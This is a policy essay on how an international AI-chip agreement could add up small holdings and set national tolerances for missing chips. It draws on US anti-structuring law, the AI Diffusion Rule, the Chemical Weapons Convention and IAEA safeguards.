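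Small deposits often have an innocent explanation. A restaurant may take in about $9,000 a day, or a shop's insurance may cover only $10,000 of cash on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a review of seizures that the IRS had made mainly because of structuring. The money was legal in about nine tenths of the sampled cases where the auditors could identify its source. These cases involved around $17 million, and the owners included restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops.

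By then the IRS had already announced, in October 2014, that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring except in unusual circumstances. Under the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it comes from an illegal source or if someone split it to hide another crime, and the owner can ask for a prompt court hearing.

An agreement on chips could repeat the mistake, because honest owners would often be close to the threshold. A laboratory with two eight-chip H100 servers, for example, has 16 chips, which is exactly the MIRI draft's limit. Suppose 5,000 laboratories have two servers for ordinary reasons and ten buyers stop at two to evade the agreement. If officials investigated everyone with 16 chips, they would find one evader for every 500 honest laboratories. Seizing the hardware before investigating would shut down a great deal of legitimate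 research.

### Small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule

Governments have come closest to adding up chip orders with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a defunct American export rule from January 2025 that set a cap for most countries. It required companies to get a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for allies and small buyers. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a copy of the text, titled *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

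The exemption for small buyers allowed each buyer to receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million per calendar year. In H100s, that is

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700.

A buyer's allowance under the exemption covered deliveries from all exporters combined, however many shipments or middlemen were involved. The buyer was defined as the ultimate parent company, so a company with 20 subsidiaries had one allowance rather than 20. A buyer also could not use the exemption to pass chips on to someone else in the same country. This would have stopped a collector without a licence from lawfully buying up the allowances of many small importers.

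The country cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the rule, added up the chips it had licensed to calculate how much of the cap each country had used. This total left out small orders because they needed no licence. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) confirms that they "do not count against country-level allocations".

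With n buyers who each use their full allowance for y years, a country could therefore import an additional

n × 1,700 × y

Ten buyers could bring in 51,000 H100s over the three years, slightly more than the cap. A hundred buyers could bring in 510,000, ten times the cap, and every order would have been legal.

Like small orders, chips for approved data center companies were outside the cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these companies had their own allowances, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's analysis, lists the amounts. The table converts them into H100s.

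| Chips going to a capped country | Counted toward the cap? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed orders | Yes | 50,000 for the country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement |
| Small exempt orders | No | 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Data centers of a company approved for that country | No | 40,000 per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Data centers of a company from the US or a close ally, approved worldwide | No | 7% of the company's own computing power |
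| Chips in factories or warehouses on the way to other customers | No | No fixed number |
| Chips delivered before 2025 | No | None |

One approved company could thus have had more than six times as many chips in a country as the "country cap" allowed. BIS also counted licences rather than chips, so the total would not have shown how many chips had arrived or were still there. The cap suited its purpose of making large foreign buyers accept security conditions, but it would have missed most of what a national limit in an international agreement needs to measure.

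The exemption was also large by the standards of the MIRI draft. Under that draft's assumptions, 1,700 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^24 FLOP, which the draft bans. They could reach 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the same export rule began to restrict models, in a little under two years.

BIS would have had trouble checking even the limit of 1,700. Buyers had to certify that they had not already used up their allowance, and exporters had to send BIS a copy within 30 days. The prescribed wording covers the type of chip but not the number. Exporters had to notify BIS in advance only of shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A dishonest buyer could therefore have ordered 190 chips from each of 20 exporters, for a total of 3,800, and signed the same false statement 20 times. BIS would have received 20 certificates with the same name, which might have raised suspicion, but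 the certificates would not have shown how many chips the buyer had ordered.

The rule was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised a replacement. In 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule with a lighter review for small shipments, and then withdrew it. A lighter review gives buyers a reason to split large orders into small shipments, so a future version would need at least the old rule's yearly total for each parent company.

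### How buyers have split and hidden orders

Most documented cases of splitting are small. Two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe smugglers who buy through shell companies, so related orders appear under different names. A rule that adds up orders by parent company works against this only if officials can find out who is behind each shell.

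Chinese buyers have also hidden restricted chips inside larger purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, including those behind the 56 restricted chips mentioned earlier. The chips were often single lines in large orders covering many products and suppliers. A state-owned research institute bought four A100s as part of a "refined communications management platform". The contract for an AI platform at a Peking University hospital combined an export-controlled Nvidia network switch with equipment from Dell and Huawei. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales.

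Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control machinery at a container terminal. The order equals about four H100s by TPP, and the gaming cards make up more than four fifths of that. An official who counted only data center chips would record less than one H100-equivalent.

Adding up a buyer's orders catches purchases that were split to stay below the reporting threshold, but it doesn't catch chips mixed in with other goods if the invoice lists only a "hospital computer system". To catch those, sellers would have to list the model and quantity of every AI chip, even when the chips are a minor part of the sale. A threshold based on the price of an order would not work, because a very expensive order may contain only four chips.

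These cases do not show that splitting is the main route for smuggled chips. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, by far the largest that Epoch AI counted, involved large quantities bought through established companies. But investigators find large cases more easily, so the public record probably undercounts small ones. Strict controls on large orders would push smugglers toward splitting, just as people split up cash transactions when those over $10,000 had to be reported.

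### An aggregation rule for chips

A rule that adds up chips must specify whose chips to count together, over what period, who has to know about the connection, and what intent makes splitting an offence. The bank rules and the Diffusion Rule handle these points differently.

| | Cash report | Crime of structuring | Diffusion Rule's small orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose amounts count together | One person's, at one bank | Those of people acting together, at any number of banks | One parent company's, from all exporters |
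| Period | One business day | No limit | One calendar year |
| Who must know | The bank | The person splitting the money | The buyer, who certifies the total |
| Intent | None | Purpose of avoiding the report | None for the limit itself |

For a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a rule might read as follows:

1. An owner's holding includes all AI chips that belong to the owner, its parent company or its subsidiaries, and all chips that anyone else holds with their money or on their instructions.
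2. The holding is the number of chips on any given day, whenever the owner acquired them. A chip leaves the total only when the owner records its sale to an identified buyer or an official certifies its destruction.
3. Sellers report every sale that brings a customer's purchases from them above one H100-equivalent in total. A national office adds up the reports from all sellers. The owner must register once the holding exceeds 16, and a seller who has reason to suspect splitting must tell the office.
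4. Anyone who divides chips or purchases in order to avoid registration commits an offence, even without knowing that this is illegal. An owner who exceeds the limit by mistake has to register late and may pay a fine, but keeps the chips.

Suppose a company sets up 20 subsidiaries that each buy 15 H100s, with the orders spread over five sellers and 18 months. A rule modelled on the cash report probably wouldn't add any of the orders together, since few would reach the same seller on the same day. The Diffusion Rule would have combined all 300 chips, but that total is well below 1,700. Under the draft above, the company would have to register.

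Suppose that 20 unrelated universities each own 15 H100s. The draft does not cover these holdings, even though together they contain as many chips as the company's. If a broker pays for the chips and decides what they run, all 300 count as the broker's holding. If the universities start training a model together on their own initiative, their holdings remain separate, and inspectors have to rely on the MIRI draft's rule about chips that work together. Adding up chips by owner therefore reduces the number of small sites that can stay off the register, but it does not cap the national total.

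The last point in the draft follows Congress's response to *Ratzlaf*. Requiring proof that buyers knew the law would reward those who avoid legal advice, and nearly everyone would be unfamiliar with a new agreement. Without any intent requirement, a university would be guilty of splitting if two of its departments each bought ten chips. Purpose is also sometimes easier to prove with chips than with cash. A restaurant has many reasons to deposit $9,000, but few honest buyers have a reason to order 300 chips through 20 new companies.

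### Where chips differ from cash

A bank's count of a customer's cash deposits returns to zero each day, even after a $9,000 deposit, because cash reports are meant to track the movement of money. Chips remain dangerous as long as they work, so a limit that resets each year lets the total grow. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. After three years the buyer would have had 5,100, just over the national tolerance of 5,000 in the earlier examples. If chips last L years, an allowance of t chips per year leads to a standing stock of about L × t. The draft rule therefore counts the chips an owner has on a given day.

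Banks also see more than chip sellers do. When someone deposits cash, the bank can identify the person making the deposit and the account receiving it, and can track the balance afterward. A chip seller sees only the sale, and its records will not change if the buyer later resells the chip, lends it or moves it to another building without telling anyone. Owners would have to report these transfers, and some would not, either to evade the rules or because they forgot.

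Chips are easier to add up than cash in some ways. Each chip has a serial number, which can prevent double counting, whereas the same $5,000 can pass through a bank many times and count each time. Few companies make AI chips, so a national office could also compare sellers' reports with factory records. The Treasury can't do the same for cash, because thousands of American banks handle it and the Treasury receives no list of who should have which banknotes.

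As prices rise, more ordinary payments exceed a fixed $10,000 limit, but the Treasury can relieve the burden by raising the limit. A limit on chips, by contrast, has to fall as training methods improve, so its burden on honest owners grows.

A law against structuring also depends on a government that wants to catch offenders. If a government divided its own chips among ministries to get around an agreement, its prosecutors would be unlikely to charge it. Foreign inspectors could still apply the rule that adds up related holdings, but they would need access to the purchase records.

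### Splitting work among cloud companies

Banking is a better model for rented chips. A cloud company keeps the hardware in its own building, has an account for each customer and measures use in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A customer could still divide work among several cloud companies, which is one form of the "compute structuring" that Kryś and colleagues warn about.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews ways to monitor such customers. Egan and Heim, for example, propose that cloud companies keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. This would not require looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari considers such record-keeping possible today because cloud companies already collect the information for billing. But each company's records cover only its own machines,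 not those that a customer owns or rents elsewhere.

Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. If every cloud company sends a warning at half that number, a customer can split the work equally among three companies, using about 94,000 hours at each, without triggering a warning. Low-communication training makes this split practical, with some loss of efficiency.

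Sixteen H100s running continuously use only 384 chip-hours a day, so they would barely show up in a daily total like the one for cash. Companies would have to add up a customer's use over at least the length of the longest training run anyone would attempt, which could be two years under a treaty.

A rule can instead attach the duty to the training run, not to the customer's use at one company. The Diffusion Rule took this approach in its guidance, under which cloud companies were to watch for customers with foreign parent companies who wanted help training a restricted model, roughly one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The guidance applied to any company that assisted, however small its share, so splitting the job among several clouds did not remove the duty. But a company that supplies a third of the chip-hours may be unable to tell how large the whole run is, and the customer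 can understate it.

Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic would help only partly. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy on cooperative systems. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud companies.

To catch payments split between banks, every bank reports to a central office, and cloud companies could do the same for chip rentals. They would report each large customer's identity and monthly chip-hours, and the office would add up each customer's total. To catch shell companies, the cloud companies would also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. The reports would reveal a good deal about honest AI companies' business, so those companies would want strict limits on who could see the figures. The office would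 cover only participating countries, so a customer could rent the rest of its chips elsewhere.

Meters in the chips could eventually reduce the dependence on customers' names. In one design Ansari describes, small circuits on each chip would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out. The issuer could add up the allowances across all chips, whether the owner or a cloud customer was using them. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Chips already in circulation would have no meter.

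## How chemical and nuclear treaties combine site thresholds and national totals

Adding up each owner's chips does not cap the national total. Negotiators of older treaties faced the same problem with toxic chemicals and nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards agreements both set thresholds for individual sites and also count each country's total. How strict each rule is depends on how dangerous the material is and how many people have a legitimate use for it.

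### One tonne per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets countries make some of the same chemicals for peaceful purposes. It sorts the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and toxins such as saxitoxin. According to *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), the criteria for Schedule 1 are whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon and whether it is only one production step away from becoming one. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site adds that Schedule 1 chemicals have limited commercial uses.

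Countries may have these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. The treaty text, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the organisation that carries out the inspections, limits both the country and its facilities:

- A country may have at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, and may acquire at most 1 tonne in any year.
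- It must do most of its production at one small facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels above 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres together.
- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Any number of other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals do not have to declare it or accept routine inspections.

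The two national limits work together, because if the treaty limited only the yearly amount, a country could save up a tonne every year, just as buyers could have accumulated chips under the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance. The limit on vessels restricts how fast the facility could make more if the government decided to break the treaty.

The laboratory exemption, like a chip exemption, allows small amounts at many sites to add up to a large total. Ten thousand laboratories that each made just under 100 g a year would together make almost a tonne. Their production counts toward the national ceiling, but they don't report it, so inspectors cannot calculate the total. This hardly matters in practice, because few laboratories have any reason to make nerve agents. A chip exemption would matter more, because thousands of laboratories have a reason to own a few AI chips.

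### Chemicals that industry needs

A one-tonne limit on chemicals in the other two schedules would close ordinary factories. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The treaty requires plants to report production above one threshold and accept routine inspections above a higher one, but it doesn't limit how much of these chemicals a country may have.

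| Chemicals | National rule | Plants report above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | At most 1 tonne | 100 g for research or medicine | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, most dangerous | Yearly totals, no ceiling | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Yearly totals, no ceiling | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Yearly totals, no ceiling | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
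| Schedule 3 | Yearly totals, no ceiling | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to processing and consumption as well as production. A plant remains covered if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, so an owner can't escape inspection by keeping production low for one year.

Inspections also become less frequent as the chemicals become more common. Inspectors monitor declared Schedule 1 facilities systematically, partly with instruments they leave on site. They visit Schedule 2 sites according to risk, at most twice a year each. For Schedule 3 they pick sites at random, and the treaty limits the visits that one country can receive in a year. The limit, which also covers inspections of plants that make other organic chemicals, is the lower of 20 and

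3 + 5% of the country's declared sites.

A country reaches the maximum of 20 inspections a year at 340 sites. If it has 1,000, each site would be inspected about once every 50 years on average. This cap would be a poor model for chips that can work together, because a country with more sites would have more places to hide chips and a lower chance of inspection at each.

The national totals are a partial check on the plants' reports. Each country has to declare how much of every Schedule 2 chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year. Suppose a government reports that its factories made 40 tonnes of a chemical with a reporting threshold of 1 tonne, and its declared plants account for 34. The other 6 tonnes must have come from at least six smaller plants, and inspectors can ask whether the country has that many. The check works only if the government includes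 small plants in its total. The treaty's wording seems to require this, but it means asking businesses that are otherwise exempt for their figures.

### When trade figures disagree

Countries must also break down their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals by trading partner. Each shipment should therefore appear in both the exporter's and the importer's declarations. If one country reports exporting 50 tonnes to another and the other reports receiving only 35, inspectors know which two governments to ask about the 15-tonne difference.

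Two countries' figures may differ for harmless reasons. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer record its cargo in different years. They can also list different trading partners for a shipment that passes through a third country, as with the Taiwanese servers that went through Malaysia. The treaty's rules for these two schedules set no limit on how large a mismatch governments may ignore and no procedure for settling one. Governments therefore have only their general duty under Article IX to consult and clear up doubts about compliance. A mismatch justifies asking questions but doesn't by itself put either country in breach.

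Even if the trade figures matched, they would not show whether any chemicals were missing. Inspectors would also need to know how much the country had at the start and end of the year, but the national totals for Schedules 2 and 3 leave out stocks, and those for Schedule 3 also leave out consumption. Schedule 1 facilities have to report how much they made, received, used, shipped and still had at the end of the year. The exporting and importing governments must also both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before almost any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, so a disagreement can surface before the shipment leaves.

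### What nuclear inspectors count

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms, which are designed to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a timely way.

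The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost during manufacturing, so they are larger than the amount in the bomb itself.

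Inspectors look for missing material by dividing each country into material balance areas. An area may be a whole plant or part of one. For each area they calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where

- PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period;
- X is everything added;
- Y is everything removed;
- PE is the physical stock at the end.

Suppose a plant begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If its staff measure 517 kg at the end, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

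At plants that handle powders and liquids, small discrepancies are normal because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. In large plants, the expected error can exceed a significant quantity. A thief can hide a loss inside this error, a tactic the glossary calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Where inspectors count whole objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation.

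The IAEA has to report the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each area, along with its margin of error. It also keeps a single inventory of all the material under safeguards in the country. It can use the area accounts to find where material went missing, and the national inventory to keep those accounts consistent with one another.

### Exempt material and its national cap

A country can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, because they have many harmless uses. The standard agreement limits the total amount a country can have exempted at any one time, however many laboratories share it. The limits are 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of the most heavily depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium.

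The 1 kg is a weighted total. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and highly enriched uranium counts for the uranium-235 it contains. For uranium between its natural enrichment and 20%, the formula is

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × (enrichment)².

Uranium enriched to 5% counts for 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 of its weight, so a country could exempt 80 kg of it, containing 4 kg of uranium-235, if it exempted nothing else in this category. The formula counts only a small fraction of the weight of material that would need a lot more work before anyone could use it in a bomb.

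| Material | Significant quantity | Most that one country may exempt | Exempt share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 1/8 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 kg of uranium-235 | 1/25 |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 4 kg of uranium-235 | about 1/19 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |

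The materials in the first three rows share a single 1 kg exemption. Even if a country pooled all its exempt plutonium, it would still be 7 kg short of a significant quantity. The exemption for natural uranium is much looser, but turning it into bomb material takes an enrichment plant or a reactor, and inspectors have other ways to look for those.

The IAEA grants exemptions only on request, so it knows how much it has exempted. An AI agreement that automatically exempted every site with up to 16 chips would give inspectors no such record.

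A separate clause prevents owners from using an exemption to confuse the accounts. If exempt material is to be processed or stored with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to it again. Otherwise, an operator could claim that a missing kilogram was exempt material that had left the building, or cover a shortage by mixing in an exempt batch. Under the glossary's broader reading of the clause, exempt material must also return to safeguards before any processing.

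### Adding up small stores of uranium

The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access in countries that accept it, combines site thresholds with a national total for uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel. Under the standard wording, which the Vatican's version uses, the government must report each location with more than 10 tonnes. For other locations with more than 1 tonne, it reports only their combined total, and only if that exceeds 10 tonnes.

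Suppose a country has one store with 15 tonnes and eight with 3 tonnes each. It must report the large store separately, plus a total of 24 tonnes for the others. Under the protocol, this reporting "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy", so the smaller owners avoid most of the paperwork. The country would not have to report fifty stores with exactly 1 tonne each, even though together they would hold five significant quantities of natural uranium.

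The rule for exports of this uranium for non-nuclear uses resembles rules against structuring. Shipments to the same country in one year count together if they total more than 10 tonnes, even if each is under 10 tonnes.

A total can cover several countries. The European Union's version, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (Lexaris), adds up the smaller locations across all the member countries that signed it and applies the export rule only to shipments that leave the European Community. Countries with a common market for AI chips could also report a joint total, without tracking every sale between them. But inspectors might then be unable to tell which government was responsible for a shortage.

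### Countries with very little material

Many countries have no reactors and only a little nuclear material in hospitals and universities. A small quantities protocol suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures for them. According to the IAEA's guide for these countries, more than 100 have concluded such a protocol.

The original version had a circular weakness. A country qualified by having little material, but according to the IAEA's account of the reform, it could keep small amounts without reporting them. Inspectors therefore had no good way to check whether it still qualified. The Board of Governors, the group of member countries that oversees the IAEA's work, decided on 20 September 2005 to change the standard text. The new version, in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), made three changes:

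1. A country with an existing or planned nuclear facility no longer qualifies.
2. Every country has to send an initial report on its nuclear material, and early design information if it decides to build a facility.
3. The IAEA may carry out inspections.

The reduced duties end when the country's total exceeds the limits for exempt material or when the country decides to build a facility, whichever comes first. The country has to warn the IAEA beforehand if it expects to exceed the limits.

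The Board couldn't change existing protocols without each country's consent. Some countries still had the old version in 2026, when Russian delegate Mikhail Kondratenkov urged them to adopt the new one in a speech to the NPT's review conference (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). An agreement on chips would face the same problem if it began with generous exemptions and tried to tighten them later.

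### Diversion from several plants

Under the detailed inspection rules that the IAEA developed from the late 1980s, inspectors tried to establish that no single plant had lost a significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. A government could exploit this by taking 4 kg from each of two plants. The government could also take the material slowly from one plant, which the glossary calls protracted diversion. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the MUF over several periods, because thefts accumulate.

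Borrowing is another way to fool inspectors who check one plant at a time. Suppose two plants each have 100 kg of plutonium on their books, and the government removes 8 kg from the first. Before inspectors visit the first plant, the government moves 8 kg there from the second, then moves it back before they visit the second. Inspectors find 100 kg both times, although the two plants together hold only 192 kg.

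If inspectors counted both plants on the same day, they would find the shortage. They could also seal the containers at the first plant before moving on, so that nobody could use the contents again without breaking a seal. Comparing one plant's shipping records with the other's receipts might reveal the transfer, unless the government had falsified both.

The standard agreement lets the IAEA combine material balance areas at different sites into one area for its own accounts. The glossary also describes a "zone approach", which covers all material of one type across some or all of a country's balance areas. Transfers inside a combined area don't change its total, so falsified records of shipments between its plants cannot hide a loss if inspectors count the material at all of them at the same time. However, the combined figure does not show which plant lost the material, and it includes the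 measurement errors of every plant.

### Judging the country as a whole

Site thresholds and national totals don't help if the material never appears in the accounts. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites in countries that had accepted full safeguards. The IAEA responded by looking more at each country as a whole, and this effort led to the Additional Protocol in 1997.

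The resulting method is called the state-level concept. It is set out in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Analysts start by listing the technically plausible ways a country could get enough bomb material. In one of the document's examples, a country has a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could:

1. take uranium from the conversion plant;
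2. secretly make it into targets for the reactor;
3. irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium;
4. separate the plutonium at a hidden site.

Inspectors then look for signs of each step. The first and third take place at declared facilities, which inspectors can visit regularly. For the others, they need wider information, such as publications, satellite images or trade records. They give priority to the steps that matter most and can reduce routine checks elsewhere. By August 2014, the IAEA was using individually tailored approaches for 53 countries, all of which had an Additional Protocol and no sign of undeclared activity.

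Several governments were uneasy about this. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), a think tank, reports that they asked which countries the method would cover and whether the IAEA could handle so much information. Some also asked whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a test of methods it would later use elsewhere.

Russia made the most detailed objections, which its ambassador presented at a safeguards conference in Vienna. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argued that the old rules had treated every plant of a given type alike, whatever the country's politics, while tailored inspections could let officials reward friendly governments and pressure others. He also warned that information from other countries might include false allegations, and that intelligence services might be tempted to use inspectors to check their own findings.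 He wanted the IAEA to disclose the sources of such information and defend it in an open discussion before the Board.

The IAEA gave assurances that the method created no new duties, did not judge a country's intentions, and kept material accounting at the center of inspections. It also partly met one of the Russian objections. In 2014 Berdennikov complained that the list of factors used to tailor inspections was incomplete and that some of the factors were subjective, including the country's cooperation with the IAEA. The 2022 glossary describes its list of six factors as exhaustive, but the list still includes cooperation. In 2026 Kondratenkov still described the method as "merely an experiment".

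The objections are partly valid, because a method that depends on analysts' judgement is easier to bias than a fixed schedule. But inspecting declared plants on a fixed schedule cannot reveal an undeclared one. The disclosure Russia wants could also expose informants, and there would be few other ways to discover a small hidden site.

### What carries over to chips

AI chips are easier to count than plutonium in powder or liquid because they are separate objects with serial numbers. By nuclear standards, an honest site should therefore have no chips unaccounted for. The earlier example of 10,000 registered sites allowed for typical errors of about five chips per site. Nuclear inspectors would treat such differences in countable items as mistakes to investigate. Inspectors could use serial numbers to identify which chips to look for, so the tolerance at registered sites could be close to zero.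 The national limit would still need some tolerance for chips sold before the agreement.

Serial numbers also make borrowing harder. If a data center brings in 100 chips from another site to replace missing ones, their numbers will not match its register. To hide the swap, the owner would have to alter the labels and any electronic IDs. Inspectors should record the numbers, and they should also test a sample of the chips because an owner could fill the empty slots with broken or weaker ones.

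The nuclear rule on recombining exempt material would work poorly for chips. Making a bomb requires bringing the plutonium together in one place, which gives inspectors a shipment to detect and the treaty a clear point at which to end the exemption. Chips in separate buildings can be used together without being moved. If an agreement copied the nuclear clause, ten exempt chips would come under monitoring when someone moved them into a registered data center, but not when someone used them to train a model with chips in 99 other laboratories. The clause would have to cover joint computing, as the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster does, and inspectors would find that much harder to detect than a shipment.

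The nuclear limit on exempt material avoids this difficulty because it applies whether or not anyone has combined the material. A national cap on exempt chips would do the same, but it would be extremely strict if it used the nuclear proportions. In the table, the significant quantity is the number of H100s needed to complete a training run in two years with no pooling loss. The exempt amount is one eighth of that number, the share allowed for plutonium.

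| Size of run (FLOP) | Significant quantity (H100s) | National exemption (H100s) | Full 16-chip sites this would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 158 | 20 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 1,584 | 198 | 12 |

Even in the last row, a country could exempt only 12 laboratories. Like Schedule 1 chemicals, AI chips might be dangerous in fairly small amounts, and like Schedule 3 chemicals, they have ordinary uses for a great many people. A strict cap works for plutonium and nerve agents because hardly anyone needs them. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays the same, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model changes.

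The Additional Protocol's rule for small stores of uranium is a better model. Owners with more than 16 H100-equivalents would register individually. The government would report only a combined total for owners with more than one but no more than 16. If 900 laboratories had nine chips each, inspectors would learn that the country had 8,100 chips at small sites, but not the laboratories' addresses. They could subtract these chips from the national balance and ask to see the records for a random sample of the owners. Governments would need to collect the figures from sellers or owners, so small owners would have some paperwork but no routine inspections. A separate cap could apply to the reported total.

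Negotiators could also copy the weighting for enriched uranium, which discounts less enriched material by more than its lower uranium-235 content alone would justify. A chip formula could discount gaming cards for their small memories and slow links as well as their lower arithmetic speed. The discount should not be too large, or thousands of cards in a warehouse would count for very little.

Something like the revised small quantities protocol would save a lot of effort in countries with few chips and no large data center. Such a country would file an initial count, accept occasional inspections, and take on full duties if its total passed a limit or it approved a large data center. It would have to report imports promptly, because a country can buy a thousand chips far more quickly than it can build a reactor.

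Chip inspectors might have to work faster than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA's older rules aimed to detect within a month an abrupt loss of separated plutonium that had not been back in a reactor, because turning it into bomb parts could take days or weeks. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 1,600 H100s working together with no loss of efficiency could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Inspectors would therefore need to investigate a large shortage within days, and the register updates that the draft requires every 90 days would be too slow to reveal it in time.

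The dispute over the state-level concept would probably recur in a chip agreement and be more intense. Chip inspectors would depend heavily on intelligence about hidden sites, and in an agreement led by the United States and China, most of that intelligence would come from each country about the other. Fixed rules could set the number of routine inspections, with more for countries that have more chips. Intelligence could trigger extra inspections under a separate procedure that lets the accused government respond. This would protect countries from arbitrary routine inspections, but governments would still argue over how much of the secret evidence they had a right to see.

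## Whether a larger economy should be allowed more missing chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same one-tonne ceiling for every member country, and 8 kg of plutonium is a significant quantity in any country. The earlier examples likewise allow every country 5,000 missing chips. But the United States has thousands of times as many AI chips as some countries, and honest bookkeeping errors could easily leave more than 5,000 of its chips unaccounted for. Negotiators could instead let the limit rise with a country's stock of chips, its economy or its population.

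### Three formulas

If T is the number of chips a country may have missing, the options are:

- a flat limit, T = F, the same for everyone;
- a share of the country's chips, T = p × S, where S is its stock;
- a share of a world total, T = P × (the country's economy ÷ the world economy), or the same formula with population.

To compare them, suppose 100 countries join, hold nearly all of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, and will tolerate 500,000 missing chips between them. Then F is 5,000, p is 1% and P is 500,000. Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China give stocks of 36 million and 5 million. The other two countries in the table are invented. The mid-sized one has 2% of the world's economy and 0.5% of its population, and the small one has 0.05% of the economy and 0.1% of the population.

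| Country | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Flat limit | 1% of its chips | By economy | By population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,000,000 | 5,000 | 360,000 | 130,000 | 21,000 |
| China | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Middling country | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Small country | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 250 | 500 |

A limit proportional to the number of chips each country has would allow the United States seven times as many missing chips as China, while one proportional to population would allow it only a quarter as many. Limits based on the size of the economy depend on how economists compare currencies. The table uses market exchange rates. If it adjusted for differences in prices instead, China's economy would be the larger of the two, and its allowance would rise to about 100,000 chips while America's would fall to about 75,000.

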